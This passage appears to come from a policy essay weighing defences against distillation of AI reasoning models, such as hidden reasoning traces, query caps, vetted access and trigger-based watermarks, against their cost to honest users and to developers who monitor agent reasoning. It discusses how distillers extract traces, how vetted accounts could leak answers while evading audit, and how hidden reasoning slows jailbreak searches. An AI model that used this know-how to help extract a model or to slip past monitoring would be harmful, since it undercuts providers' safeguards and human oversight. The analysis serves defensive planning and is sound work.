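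However, an average over known attacks doesn't show how well the best attack works. If 499 methods always failed and one always succeeded, the average would also be 0.2%, and distillers would use the one that worked. The test also doesn't measure what a student can learn from the summaries and answers that remain visible.

Anthropic estimates that real distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). The estimate leaves out undetected campaigns and measures tokens rather than the ability they transfer. If a campaign as large as MiniMax's, with 13 million exchanges, were cut a hundredfold, it would still yield 130,000 exchanges, more than the 114,000 examples in Guha and colleagues' second training set.

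Neither company's figure is very informative about hazardous knowledge, because a person who wants one dangerous fact doesn't need the reasoning behind it. Hiding reasoning traces helps protect such facts mainly by slowing the search for a jailbreak, as it did in Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments.

### What honest users pay

Customers already pay for reasoning they can't read. With binding, they may pay for it twice if a developer corrects an earlier message and the service drops the reasoning that followed, because the model may have to produce it again. Honest customers may also pay for requests that Anthropic blocks by mistake, even when the model gives no response, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) points out.

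O'Shei's main complaint is about safety. Developers read an agent's reasoning to find out why it is doing something, and that reasoning often contains the first sign that the agent has gone wrong, which a summary may leave out. The provider could monitor the full trace itself and warn the customer, but the customer would then depend on the provider to know what counts as a problem in the customer's business. However, Javaheri and colleagues cite evidence that summaries benefit users by stopping models from leaking passwords and access keys that appear in the full trace.

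Hiding reasoning traces also deprives researchers of material. Muennighoff and colleagues built s1 from Gemini's visible traces, which nobody could now do in the same way with a current Gemini model.

Tight query limits hurt heavy users most. A company that tests its product with 50,000 automated questions a night would exceed a lifetime cap of 10,000 on the first night. It may not need to see the model's reasoning, so a provider could let it choose between many queries with short answers and fewer queries with full reasoning traces.

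### Larger allowances for vetted customers

A provider could restrict everyone by default and give more access to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. This approach works best in a narrow field. Javaheri and colleagues think blanket changes to answers can't stop distillation, but they approve of Anthropic's safeguards on cybersecurity questions to Claude Fable 5, which reportedly stopped a rival's attempt to copy the model's cybersecurity skills. Those safeguards also hinder people who repair software. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* aims to help these defenders while limiting misuse, and vetted access is one way to do both.

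Vetting also makes each approved account more valuable to a distiller. Suppose a provider approves 10,000 organisations and lets each send a million queries a year with full traces. If one organisation in 1,000 passes its answers on or has its access key stolen, distillers could get 10 million answers a year from ten accounts. Those accounts would have good reasons for heavy use, so an auditor would find them harder to spot than thousands of fake ones.

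The provider can reduce this risk by giving customers only what their work requires. A virologist may need detailed answers about viruses but no reasoning traces. A company debugging an agent needs traces of that agent's work but doesn't need traces for 50,000 competition problems.

Watermarks could help identify a customer who passes answers on. Ma and colleagues hid a secret association in 10% of their rewritten traces, so that a student model trained on them would respond to a trigger in a recognizable way. Five test questions identified a student with 8 billion weights in all 100 trials, with no false alarms. For a student with 3 billion weights, five questions worked 55% of the time and 20 questions worked 99% of the time. The mark also survived paraphrasing. A provider could try giving each vetted customer a different mark, although Ma and colleagues didn't test that. The mark would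 reveal the source only after someone had trained a model on the answers.

Vetting leaves out people who can't prove a professional purpose, such as students and volunteers who maintain free software. A provider would have to keep the default service good enough for them, which limits how much it can remove from each answer.

### Comparing protection with cost

The student experiments measured differences in scores, but a provider setting a budget needs to know how many extra queries would make up the difference. Researchers could estimate this from the same curves of dangerous ability against number of queries that would help to set a cap. They would draw one curve each for students trained on full traces, summaries, traces rebuilt from summaries, and answers alone. All the students would go through the same reinforcement learning before being tested on long cybersecurity tasks.

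If students needed 100,000 queries with rebuilt traces to match 10,000 with full ones, hiding the traces would protect the model as much as a tenfold cut in the query budget. If they needed only 11,000, hiding the traces would add very little protection.

The same researchers would have programmers, scientists and people who supervise agents do their normal work with each version of the service, and record how many tasks they finished, how many queries they sent and how many agent failures they caught. A provider could then compare hiding traces with a lower query cap that gives the same protection, and choose whichever interferes less with its users' work.
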